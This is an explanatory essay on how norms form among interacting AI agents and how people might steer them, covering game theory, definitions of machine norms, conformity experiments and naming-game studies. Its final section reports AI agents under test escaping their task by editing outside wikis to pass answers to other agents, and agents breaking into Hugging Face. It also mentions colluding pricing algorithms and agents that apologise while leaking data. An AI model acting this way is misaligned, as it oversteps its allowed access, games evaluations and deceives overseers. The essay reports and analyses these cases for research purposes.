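# Steering the norms that form among AI agents toward human welfare, compared with legislating them

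## AI agents, games and stable patterns of behaviour

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Most agents today run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to follow instructions and produce text, including commands to other software. When such agents interact repeatedly, they can settle into shared patterns of behaviour that nobody wrote down. Some of these patterns are norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) defines a norm, roughly, as a pattern that is kept going by the agents' reactions to one another and in whose place a different one could have formed. This raises the questions of whether people can influence which patterns form so that they serve human welfare, and how this compares with the more familiar approach of declaring and enforcing rules.

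Engineers call a group of interacting agents a multi-agent system. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call a system's behaviour "emergent" when it arises from the interaction of the system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts individually. If they are right that such behaviour exists among AI agents, testing one agent alone may reveal little about what a thousand will do together.

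### Where agents meet

In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic ran a week-long market in its San Francisco office in which its model, Claude, did all the trading (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and buy, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel, with no human intervention once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards handed over the actual goods. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Anthropic calls the exercise a pilot, and volunteers from one office selling their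 unwanted belongings are an easy case.

Commerce outside the office is moving the same way. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, who calls the sudden emergence of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point". Mastercard sells payment tools for such agents, so the remark is not neutral.

Better numbers exist for shared code. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to software by opening a pull request, which others then review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents and found that AI had reviewed 248,641 of them. In 45,269 cases, the reviewer was a different product from the author. These cross-product reviews rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. They still cover only about 1.6% of the agent-written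 pull requests, and people may have reviewed the same code as well. But the same pairings recur often. In about 18,000 cases, OpenAI's Codex wrote the code and GitHub's Copilot reviewed it.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-style discussion site whose users are AI agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by some 185,000 active agents up to early October. Agents vote on one another's posts, and the feed can rank posts by those votes, so what some agents do affects what others see. But weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Security researchers also traced the 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 people, and found that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. An agent's posts depend on its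 owner's instructions, what it reads, and its record of earlier exchanges.

### How an agent adapts without retraining

That record matters because it is usually the only part of an agent that changes during use. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and developers normally leave them fixed after release. But before each step, the model reads a context containing its instructions, its actions so far and their results. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) defines in-context learning as the ability to adapt to new tasks from information in the prompt without updating the model's parameters.

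Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured how much an agent can improve by using a record of its past attempts, without changes to its weights. They gave a small open model 109 tasks in four settings, including a single code repository and a single database, where earlier tasks held clues to later ones. They scored the agent on each task before it had any experience of that task. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. When the researchers replayed its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, the best policy for choosing which attempts to keep raised success to 49.4%. Also updating the weights raised it only to 51.6%.

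Agents with a record needed fewer lookups, but they also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied agents working alone, but a similar tendency among interacting agents might help a pattern of behaviour persist after the reasons for it are gone. A context is also finite, so keeping old experiences in it leaves less room for new ones.

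When an agent deals with other agents, the record holds their past moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats a language model as a predictor. Given the rules and the history of play, the model assigns a probability to each strategy its opponent might be following, and a different history yields different probabilities. The evidence that such predictions approximate the ideal statistical rule for learning from data comes from repeated settings that stay the same. Other agents, however, also adapt, partly in response to the agent trying to predict them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that mainstream AI development neglects this adaptation, because developers train and test systems against a fixed world and then release them into one that reacts.

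### A game with two stable outcomes

Game theory can help work out where such mutual adjustment can end. A game is any situation in which each participant's result (its payoff) depends on the others' choices as well as its own. For example, two agents trading on behalf of their owners might each choose between A, honestly disclosing what its owner wants, and B, withholding that information. If both choose A, they find the best deal and each gets 4. If both choose B, they settle for a poorer deal and each gets 2. If one chooses A and the other B, the agent that discloses gets 0 and the one that withholds gets 3.

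| Payoff to an agent that plays | when the other plays A | when the other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

If both agents play A, one that switched alone to B would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. If both play B, one that switched alone to A would lower its payoff from 2 to 0. Neither agent gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are stable. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. Both agents are better off when both play A, but an agent among B-players cannot bring that about alone.

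In a coordination game, each player does best to match the other. A simple example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone chooses the same one. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The A/B game is slightly mixed-motive, since an agent playing B would rather meet an A-player than another B-player. The conflict becomes decisive if the payoff for holding back against an honest partner rises from 3 to 5. B then has the higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were honest. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which A needs outside support, such as a penalty for B or the loss of future business. With the original payoffs, A can last without such support once enough agents play it.

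The payoffs determine how many agents must play A before it becomes the better choice. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let p be the share that plays A. An agent playing A gets 4 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it averages 4p. An agent playing B averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, which means that more than two thirds of the population must already play A (p > 2/3).

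If the agents gradually switch to whichever choice currently has the higher average payoff, the outcome depends on how many start with A. If 70% do, A averages 2.8 and B averages 2.7, so B-players switch until everyone plays A and gets 4. If 60% do, the averages are 2.4 and 2.6, so A-players switch to B. Each switch lowers the payoff for the remaining A-players, until everyone plays B and gets 2. The set of starting points that leads to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Here the worse equilibrium's basin is twice as wide as the better one's, and it includes the even split that results when agents make their first choice by coin toss.

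Trivedi and colleagues see the same structure in real deployments of AI. They write that several equilibria are generally possible and can differ sharply in welfare. Details such as the timing and scale of a release, or the design of an interface, may decide which equilibrium a system settles into, and habits and infrastructure can then make a bad one hard or impossible to leave. Their position paper relies on older threshold models of social behaviour for this point. It makes a good case that AI agents could get stuck in this way, but gives no indication of how often they do.

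### Rules designed in advance and conventions that emerge

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered mobile robots that share a building but have many different programmers. No single programmer could control all the robots, which would come and go. If the robots negotiated each conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, restrictions that designers choose beforehand and every programmer respects, such as keeping to the right of the path.

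A law of this kind can easily be too strict. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws sent every robot on a single snaking loop through all the points of a grid. This prevented collisions, but a robot might have to travel the entire grid to reach a neighbouring point. A more elaborate law, for robots that could sense their neighbours, allowed nearly direct routes. Finding a useful law is also hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, although they identified restricted versions that a computer can solve efficiently. The scheme also assumed that every agent obeys. Agents on an open market have many designers, and Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that some laws might be considered irrational where each agent has a different designer.

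The 1995 paper ended with the question of whether agents could converge on a law by trial and error. Shoham and Tennenholtz took up that question in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997). They argued that designers cannot settle every rule beforehand, because the designers may not know what the society of agents will look like, or it may change. In their example, a factory's robots must choose between two attachment parts that came out two years after the robots were designed. Either part works, but conversion is expensive when robots choose different ones.

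Shoham and Tennenholtz gave every agent a rule called highest cumulative reward, under which an agent switches to the other action if that action has earned more in total over the recent past. Agents met in random pairs and used only the record of their own actions and payoffs. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for a certain class of games, a population that runs long enough will reach a shared convention with a probability as close to one as desired, and will never leave it afterwards. In simulations of a pure coordination game, agents converged at a rate close to the theoretical limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same rule eventually led to cooperation, but so slowly that they judged it useless for most practical applications.

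Agents in the coordination game reached agreement more often when they discarded old observations. In 4,000 runs with 100 agents, more than 85% of the agents came to agree in 3,010 runs when they remembered everything, and in 3,298 when each agent wiped its record after every switch. Old observations describe how the population used to behave. A language model's finite context may therefore be less of a handicap in forming conventions than in solving tasks, although language models don't follow the simple arithmetic these agents use and may behave quite differently.

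The theorem does not cover the A/B game with its original payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. It requires any two conventions with positive payoffs to have equal payoffs, and some mismatch to produce a loss. Under the original payoffs, agents that start without a record and choose the action with the highest cumulative reward would never switch, because an untried action has a total of zero and no action ever earns less than that. Subtracting 2.5 from every payoff makes the theorem apply without changing either equilibrium or the two-thirds threshold. Two agents that both play B then each record a loss and abandon B, and the population ends up in A. The two-thirds threshold therefore holds for agents that compare average payoffs, but agents that learn in another way can have quite different basins of attraction in the same game.

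Nobody needs to care which part the factory robots settle on, but the outcome of the A/B game matters a great deal. This opens a third option, steering, besides designing the rule in advance and leaving it to emerge. People can steer by changing the conditions under which the agents interact, for instance by paying them to play A until enough of them do, so that A emerges. Legislating would mean declaring that agents must play A and penalising those that do not.

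The other addition is a test of success. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that designers may have goals that the agents' payoffs do not reflect, but set such goals aside. Human welfare is one such goal. The numbers in the table measure what the agents get, and a pattern that is excellent for them can be bad for everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned, without explicit communication, to charge more than a competitive market would allow. This equilibrium was good for the sellers, but the buyers, who had no agent in the game, paid higher prices.

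## What counts as a norm among machines

Agents can all behave the same way without following a norm. A thousand agents might query the same database because no other holds the data they need. How they treat one another does not explain this pattern, and changing how they do so would not change the pattern. Anyone who hopes to steer norms has to distinguish them from such patterns. The usual definitions are of limited help because they come from the study of people and refer to beliefs and feelings that a program may not have.

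The same difficulty arises with animals. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) says the debate over whether animals such as chimpanzees have norms has stalled because researchers cannot agree on which mental capacities a norm requires. It proposes looking first for a "socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community", and only then studying the mental processes behind it. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022) gives a reason to do the same with people. Different norms and different individuals probably rely on different mental processes, so no single process can be used to identify a norm.

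### A definition based on behaviour

Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* applies this approach to AI. It counts a regularity in a community as a norm if the members maintain it socially and it is one of several possible equilibria, so similar communities can end up with different regularities.

Social maintenance requires three things. Agents must be able to affect one another. Each must have a stake in something, which Anagnou and Salge define as acting differently when that thing is under threat, whether or not the agent feels anything. And agents must be able to affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment. On a marketplace where buyers rate sellers, for example, a selling agent that changes its conduct when its rating drops has a stake in the rating, which buyers can affect.

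The definition leads to three tests, which researchers can run in order on any group of agents:

1. **Regularity.** Measure the behaviour across the population. If the agents do not become more alike, they have no shared pattern, and the other two tests are unnecessary.
2. **Social maintenance.** Stop the agents from rewarding or punishing one another, for instance by switching off the ratings. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, find out whether the same community maintained it earlier. If so, it still counts, like a norm that people keep to after enforcement has lapsed. If not, it is either *environmental scaffolding*, which means that the surroundings alone produce it (as with the database), or an *emulated regularity*, which some other community maintained and the agents acquired in training.
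3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times under similar conditions. If different runs settle on different behaviours, the regularity is a norm. If every run ends in the same place, it is *social scaffolding*: the agents' reactions to one another keep the pattern going, but the way they interact leads to only one result.

The environment and a norm can also shape the same behaviour together. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which labourers paid landowners with a share of the crop. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why they shared the crop at all. But the environment did not determine the size of the shares, because almost everyone within a village used the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones.

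Few published studies of language models let us fully judge whether a behavior is a norm, because most researchers did not set out to remove what maintains the behavior or to look for different outcomes across runs. The experiment may be impractical in live systems, since a marketplace, for example, is unlikely to switch off its ratings for a test. Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing such a system from its logs and intervening in the replay.

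### Definitions based on expectations or head counts

The best-known philosophical account of convention is David Lewis's, from 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences as everyone else among the possible combinations of actions. If all but one conform, everyone must also prefer that the last one conform too, and there must be an alternative regularity of which the same would be true. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

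Philosophers have attacked almost every clause of David Lewis's definition of convention. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. The same surely holds for software agents.

The clause about preferences is a bigger problem for steering. In the A/B game, an agent that withholds information would rather meet an honest partner than another withholder, so it does not want everyone to withhold. General withholding is therefore not a convention in Lewis's sense. General honesty does not qualify either, because a convention must have a suitable alternative, and the only other stable outcome is general withholding. Seumas Miller raised this objection using a hunting game with much the same structure. Lewis's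 definition thus excludes a population stuck in a poor equilibrium when a better one is available, which is the case where steering could help most.

*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri 2006) defines social norms for situations in which interests partly conflict. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it as long as enough others follow it and enough others expect them to, perhaps with sanctions for those who don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who cares only about the payoff will always defect, but someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers to cooperate when others do. For norm followers, the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria.

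Bicchieri rejects definitions of norms based only on behaviour. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but each person would continue if the others stopped, so this is a shared habit and not a norm. When a norm forbids something, there may be no behaviour to observe. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. A norm of reciprocity shaped their behaviour, even though they avoided situations in which they would have to follow it.

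The three tests can handle the first two objections because they involve intervening as well as watching. Tooth-brushing would continue if nobody could reward or punish it, so it fails the test of social maintenance. A prohibition becomes visible when the penalties are removed and agents start doing what it forbade. The Ik are a harder case because if agents avoid every situation to which a norm applies, the tests would reveal the avoidance but might not reveal the norm behind it.

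Bicchieri's conditions are hard to establish in machines. A language model can easily write that others expect it to be honest, whether or not that expectation affects its behavior. Accepting such statements as evidence would mean counting norms that exist only in text. Westra and colleagues note that Bicchieri's account seems to require the ability to think about what others think ought to be done. Requiring this ability would exclude simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error, even if they enforce a pattern of behavior on one another.

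But the two approaches are more similar than they seem. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that a person may never notice, and suggests finding them by asking what the person would do if, for example, everyone else turned out to be lying. An experimenter can put an AI agent in that situation and observe what it does.

In some machines, the expectations can be read directly. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that gather apples and can clean a polluted river. Each agent stores a probability for every rule on a list, such as a duty to clean the river, updates it as it observes what the others do, and complies with the rules it rates as likely. Groups converged on shared rules and kept them as newcomers replaced experienced agents. A definition of norms based on expectations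 suits these agents because their designers built the expectations in, but language models come with no such list.

Older researchers on multi-agent systems mostly considered a norm to have emerged once a set share of the agents had adopted a behaviour. According to Anagnou and Salge, this share ranged from 35% to 100% across the literature. This test was reasonable for researchers who had designed the agents and knew how behaviour spread among them. With language models it includes too much, since copies of one model may give the same answer without ever having interacted. It can also miss a norm that a small minority maintains among its own members.

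### A model that agrees with a scripted majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People often repeated the wrong answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, gave a written version of this experiment to four families of small open models. They took factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked the model each question again below the same wrong answer from up to nine earlier participants.

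All the models sometimes switched to the majority's answer, and did so more readily when they had been less confident in their own. When the participants gave different wrong answers, the accuracy of Llama 3, the model the researchers checked, hardly fell, so unanimity mattered more than the presence of other answers. A single dissenter reduced conformity in the more susceptible models, even though the dissenter was also wrong.

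Current models also conform to a group, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To find the words each model tended to use, they had it fill a gap in a sentence 100 times. The model then chose between words after reading that up to ten invented participants had all picked the one it chose less often on its own. With ten participants, that word's share rose by 49 percentage points on average if it was one of the model's usual words. If the model had never written the word, the rise was 30 points when its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite and zero when it was far off. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this, and their study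 used only ten sentences.

Agreeing with the group is a regularity among these models, but it is not a norm they maintain among themselves. The other participants are lines of text that cannot react to anything the model does, so there is no interaction and no way to affect a stake. Anagnou and Salge classify it as an emulated regularity, one that human communities maintained and that the models learned from what those people wrote.

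The models may still have a stake in agreeing. People conform partly because others may know better and partly because they want acceptance, and only the second motive gives others something to grant or withhold. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by having six models vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave each model a preference and stated that its peers preferred the other fruit. In one condition the ballot was secret, and in another everyone would see the model's name and vote.

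The named ballot raised conformity in four of the six models. Five models conformed more when told that the vote would count in a performance review than they did with a named ballot that would not count. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review.

This evidence is weaker than the 120 repetitions per condition suggest, because three of the models ran at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The question was also trivial, and a model might take the mention of a review as a hint about how the experimenter wants it to act. Still, a sentence about how others would react changed votes, which is how we would expect a model with a stake to behave.

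### Stakes that come from training

Anagnou and Salge call a stake like this one *emulated*. Training leads the model to act as though agreement mattered to it. An instruction to maximise points, by contrast, creates a stake that lasts only while the instruction is in the context, and its effects are largely predictable because someone added it deliberately. Most emulated stakes are unintended, so people discover them only after they have formed.

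A model can acquire stakes at two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a vast amount of human text and picks up the habits recorded there. In fine-tuning, developers train it further, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show where a stake came from. Zhu and colleagues found that versions fine-tuned to follow instructions conformed less than the originals, and much less for Gemma 2 and Llama 3. This suggests that the tendency to conform came from human text and that fine-tuning weakened it. Fine-tuning can also create stakes. For example, rewarding responses that people like is one known cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

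Emulated stakes matter because agents in real use rarely have a score to maximise. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that is also trying to be helpful to the supplier's agent. What it treats as at stake depends on its training, so a table of payoffs will not show which norms many such agents would form. Most experiments so far supply a payoff, so they show that language models can sustain norms when given a stake but provide little evidence about the norms that would form from the stakes models already have.

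Those stakes may also apply poorly to language models. People care about their reputation because other people can act on it, but a language model may defer to a group that can do nothing to it. In another case that Anagnou and Salge discuss, language models chose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, research abstracts and film summaries. They preferred the machine-written ones more often than human judges did, although nobody had told them to. If such models start making purchasing decisions, this preference could pressure people to write with AI.

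If a norm is by definition maintained by rewards from others, fine-tuning looks like social maintenance, because people reward the model for responding as they prefer. Anagnou and Salge accept this but consider it a special kind. Unlike a dog that already wants the treat it gets for sitting, a model in training has a stake in the reward only because the developer set things up that way. The reward is gone after release, and any habit that remains, such as politeness, is an emulated regularity. It can become a norm of the deployed group only if the agents there react to polite and rude behaviour, and those reactions affect how they behave.

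The disagreement depends on who belongs to the community, since a regularity that outlives its enforcement still counts as a norm if the same community once enforced it. If the community includes the people who rated the model's responses, the model's politeness counts, like that of an adult whose parents stopped correcting them long ago. If it includes only the deployed agents, politeness doesn't count, because none of them ever enforced it. The narrower boundary is more useful for steering because it separates behaviour that other agents' reactions sustain from behaviour that they don't. Changing those reactions is unlikely to shift the second kind, so retraining is more promising there. The boundary is less clear when agents train together and affect one another's rewards, since they then maintain the behaviour among themselves during training.

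### Races, price wars and empty apologies

Firms that trade on electronic markets compete to react milliseconds before their rivals. Each firm's speed cuts into the others' profits, so the pressure to be fast is social, but no firm can penalise another for being fast. Every market of this design moves toward the highest speed that technology allows, so the race fails the test of multiple equilibria and counts as social scaffolding rather than a norm.

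Anagnou and Salge describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to penalise one another's price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs ended at a range of prices above the competitive level. These high prices seem to meet all three tests for a norm, so calling something a norm in this sense does not mean endorsing it.

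Language models can respond to a penalty in words alone. An agent that has leaked confidential data might apologise, promise to stop, and then do it again. Anagnou and Salge therefore measure regularities in what agents do, not in what they say. If harsher penalties lead only to longer apologies, the penalties are not acting on a stake that governs the leaking, so they do not maintain a norm against it. Apologising could itself be a norm, however, if agents give better treatment to those that apologise. A supervisor who relied on the agents' messages might then mistake it for a norm of confidentiality while the leaks continued.

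### When there is nothing to select

A steerer can use the tests to work out what kind of change could succeed. If several outcomes are reachable, the steerer can try to move the population towards one of them. The trading race has no other reachable outcome, because a firm that held back would lose to the first rival that did not. Only a change in how the market operates will end the race.

Sometimes adding a sanction is enough to restore a choice between equilibria. In the version of the A/B game where withholding from an honest partner yields 5, the only equilibrium is for everyone to withhold. Suppose that honest agents could subtract 2 from the payoff of any partner that withholds, without reducing their own payoffs. The 5 would fall to 3, which would restore the original game with its two equilibria.

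The test of multiple equilibria counts only outcomes that a population reaches from similar starting conditions, so its result can depend on the size of the group. Suppose agents in the original A/B game make their first choice by coin toss and then gradually switch to whichever action earns more on average. In a group of ten, honesty prevails if at least eight agents start with it, which happens in about one run in 18. (The threshold is slightly above two thirds because no agent meets itself.) In a group of 100, at least 68 must start with it, which happens in about one run in 5,000. General withholding is therefore a norm in the small group but, for practical purposes, social scaffolding in the large one, although the payoffs and both equilibria are the same. Anagnou and Salge report a similar effect of group size in experiments where language models try to agree on a word.

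But the large group still differs from the trading firms, because general honesty would last in the group if someone could get 68 agents to start with it, whereas slow trading would collapse as soon as one firm sped up. A population that fails the test of multiple equilibria is therefore worth placing in the preferred pattern to see whether it stays. If it does, changing where the agents start may be enough; otherwise, the structure of their interaction has to change first.

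## How norms form among AI agents, in experiments and in open use

In experiments, language models can form a norm, or something very close to one, from scratch. The best evidence comes from the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same name without discussing it first. Researchers had already used this game to study how groups of people settle on shared words. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play it.

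### The naming game

In the standard version, 24 copies of one model share a pool of ten names, each a letter of the alphabet. Every encounter follows the same steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads a prompt containing the rules, the ten letters in a newly shuffled order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record lists its own choice, its partner's choice, whether they matched, and the points it earned.
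3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing what the other picks.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records, and drops the oldest entry once a record is full.

The prompt instructs the agent to maximise its own points, given how its co-player behaves. It does not mention a wider population or how the program chooses partners, so it contains no instruction to reach agreement across the group.

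All records start empty, so the first choices are little more than guesses. Two agents guessing among ten letters match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points on average (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35). Several letters are about equally popular for a while, then one becomes more popular than the rest, and soon every agent uses it every time. Three of the four models reached this point by round 15, where a round has enough encounters for each agent to have at least one on average. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed, and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

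Meta's Llama 2 was the slowest of the four models. The others were Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four came out in 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so the exact speeds and preferences probably don't apply to current models.

The agreed letter does well on the tests for a norm. Agents in a run come to choose the same letter, and different runs end on different letters. An agent that departs from the agreed letter loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, because its partner still chooses that letter. Each agent therefore has a stake that other agents can affect, although only because the prompt supplies it.

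Some of the agreement in the naming game may come from a tendency to copy rather than from social maintenance, and copying would continue if the points stopped. Ashery and colleagues mention other experiments in which language models reached consensus without any incentive, at least in groups below a certain size. A version of the game that showed each partner's choice but awarded no points could separate the effect of copying from that of the points.

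When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A on its first move. This result is less interesting because the agreement came from a habit the agents already shared, not from selection by the group.

### A biased group of unbiased agents

Without A in the pool, some letters still won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the list cannot explain this, because the program reshuffled it for every agent at every encounter. The agents' initial preferences cannot fully explain it either, because individual Llama 2 and Claude agents with empty records showed no significant preference among the ten letters, but their groups had favourites.

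Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Over 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. On the second move, agents kept their letter about 99% of the time if it had just matched their partner's, and switched to their partner's letter about 97% of the time if it had not. Across the four equally likely histories, they picked M 48.7% of the time, still close to even.

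On the third move it rose to 56.3%. The table below gives the choices behind this figure. The last column in each row covers the same history with Q and M swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have equal numbers in both columns.

| An agent's first two encounters | Chance that it next picks M | Chance that it next picks Q, with the letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Picked M and met Q, then picked Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
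| Matched on Q, then picked Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Picked Q and met M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Nearly four fifths of the group's tilt towards M comes from agents that have failed twice, once with each letter. Such an agent can copy its latest partner's letter or stay with the one it has just used. It usually copies when the partner's letter was M, but less than half the time when it was Q.

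A tilt of six percentage points is enough to start a feedback loop. Later partners are slightly more likely to say M, so matches on M become more common, and agents keep letters that match. The payoffs don't cause the bias, because with two letters, gaining 100 for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch makes either letter the better choice once more than half the group uses it. A developer who tested a single agent with an empty record would find nothing wrong. The bias also appeared in models without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot be its only cause.

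Once a group had reached agreement by itself, it kept to the agreed letter. But when Ashery and colleagues started a Llama 3.1 group in full agreement on the less favoured letter, the group switched to the other one on its own. Both agreements are equilibria based on the payoffs alone, but only one was stable in this group because the agents did not simply follow the payoffs. Other groups kept the less favoured letter until a committed minority of agents that always used the alternative became large enough.

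All of this depends on the record in the agent's prompt, so the design of that record may matter as much as the model. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) studies this in a related game, where a sender describes an object in an artificial code and a receiver must identify the object. Some agents had only a history of past rounds, while others also had a notebook or a codebook with ten slots. The study attributes the emergence of a shared code to how memory is organised. But senders were instructed to "develop consistent signal-to-object conventions", so the study is weaker evidence that conventions form without such an instruction.

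### Why large groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), much the same team, then examined what happens as the group grows in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

Running thousands of language models through thousands of encounters would cost too much, so the researchers simulated the agents. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can have only 1,365 possible records. For each record, the researchers extracted the probability that the model would choose each word. They then used these probabilities to draw the simulated agents' choices without running the model again. Runs with the actual models gave closely matching results.

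In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, each of which appeared with both Llama and GPT-4o:

- **Amplifying a preference.** Individual agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and interaction made agreement on "Mexican" more likely still.
- **Creating a preference.** Individual agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African".
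- **Reversing a preference.** Individual agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups tended to settle on "gay".

The choice of model could also change which option a group converged on. Individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

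Larger groups had stronger preferences. As the researchers enlarged a group of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100%. Every model and word pair had a group size beyond which all the runs that reached agreement ended on the same word. This threshold was only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size could even determine whether a preference reversed, as Llama groups favoured "gay" over "straight" only when they had at least six agents.

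As in the A/B game with coin-toss starts, luck matters less as the group grows. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with what physicists call a mean-field equation, which tracks the share of agents with each possible record instead of following individuals:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose record is currently k, and the left side is the rate at which this share changes. Every encounter gives an agent a new record, so agents leave record k in proportion to how many have it, which gives the term −xₖ. Agents with other records also arrive at k. In a random pairing, the first agent has record i and the second has record j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that this meeting leaves the first agent with record k. Summing over all i and j gives the total arrivals at k, as a share of the group.

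The group stops changing when, for every possible record, as many agents arrive at it as leave it. This happens when all records contain only the same word and the agents keep choosing it. Such an agreement is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the favoured word was stable, or agreement on either word was. In the second case, the outcome depends on the starting point, but every agent starts with an empty record, so all large groups start and end in the same place. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large groups never settled.

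A pilot with 24 agents can therefore produce a mixture of outcomes that a deployment of 10,000 never would. Someone steering the norms can also use the equation to predict whether a large group that starts out agreeing on the less favoured word would keep using it.

The thresholds themselves are less useful because the experimental conditions differ from open use. Flint and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same model, let agents choose between only two words, and paired them at random. Agents in open use run on many models and meet some partners far more often than others.

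### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began communicating in a way nobody had planned. Each agent answered a series of timed questions about public statistics from inside a sandbox, a closed environment. Some discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from there, and agents further along in the test began posting their questions and answers on the wikis for those behind them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the full record of about 15,000 edits, which independent researchers had recovered and published. The paper adds that in July, agents from the same OpenAI infrastructure broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that these agents had been leaving notes on outside sites since May.

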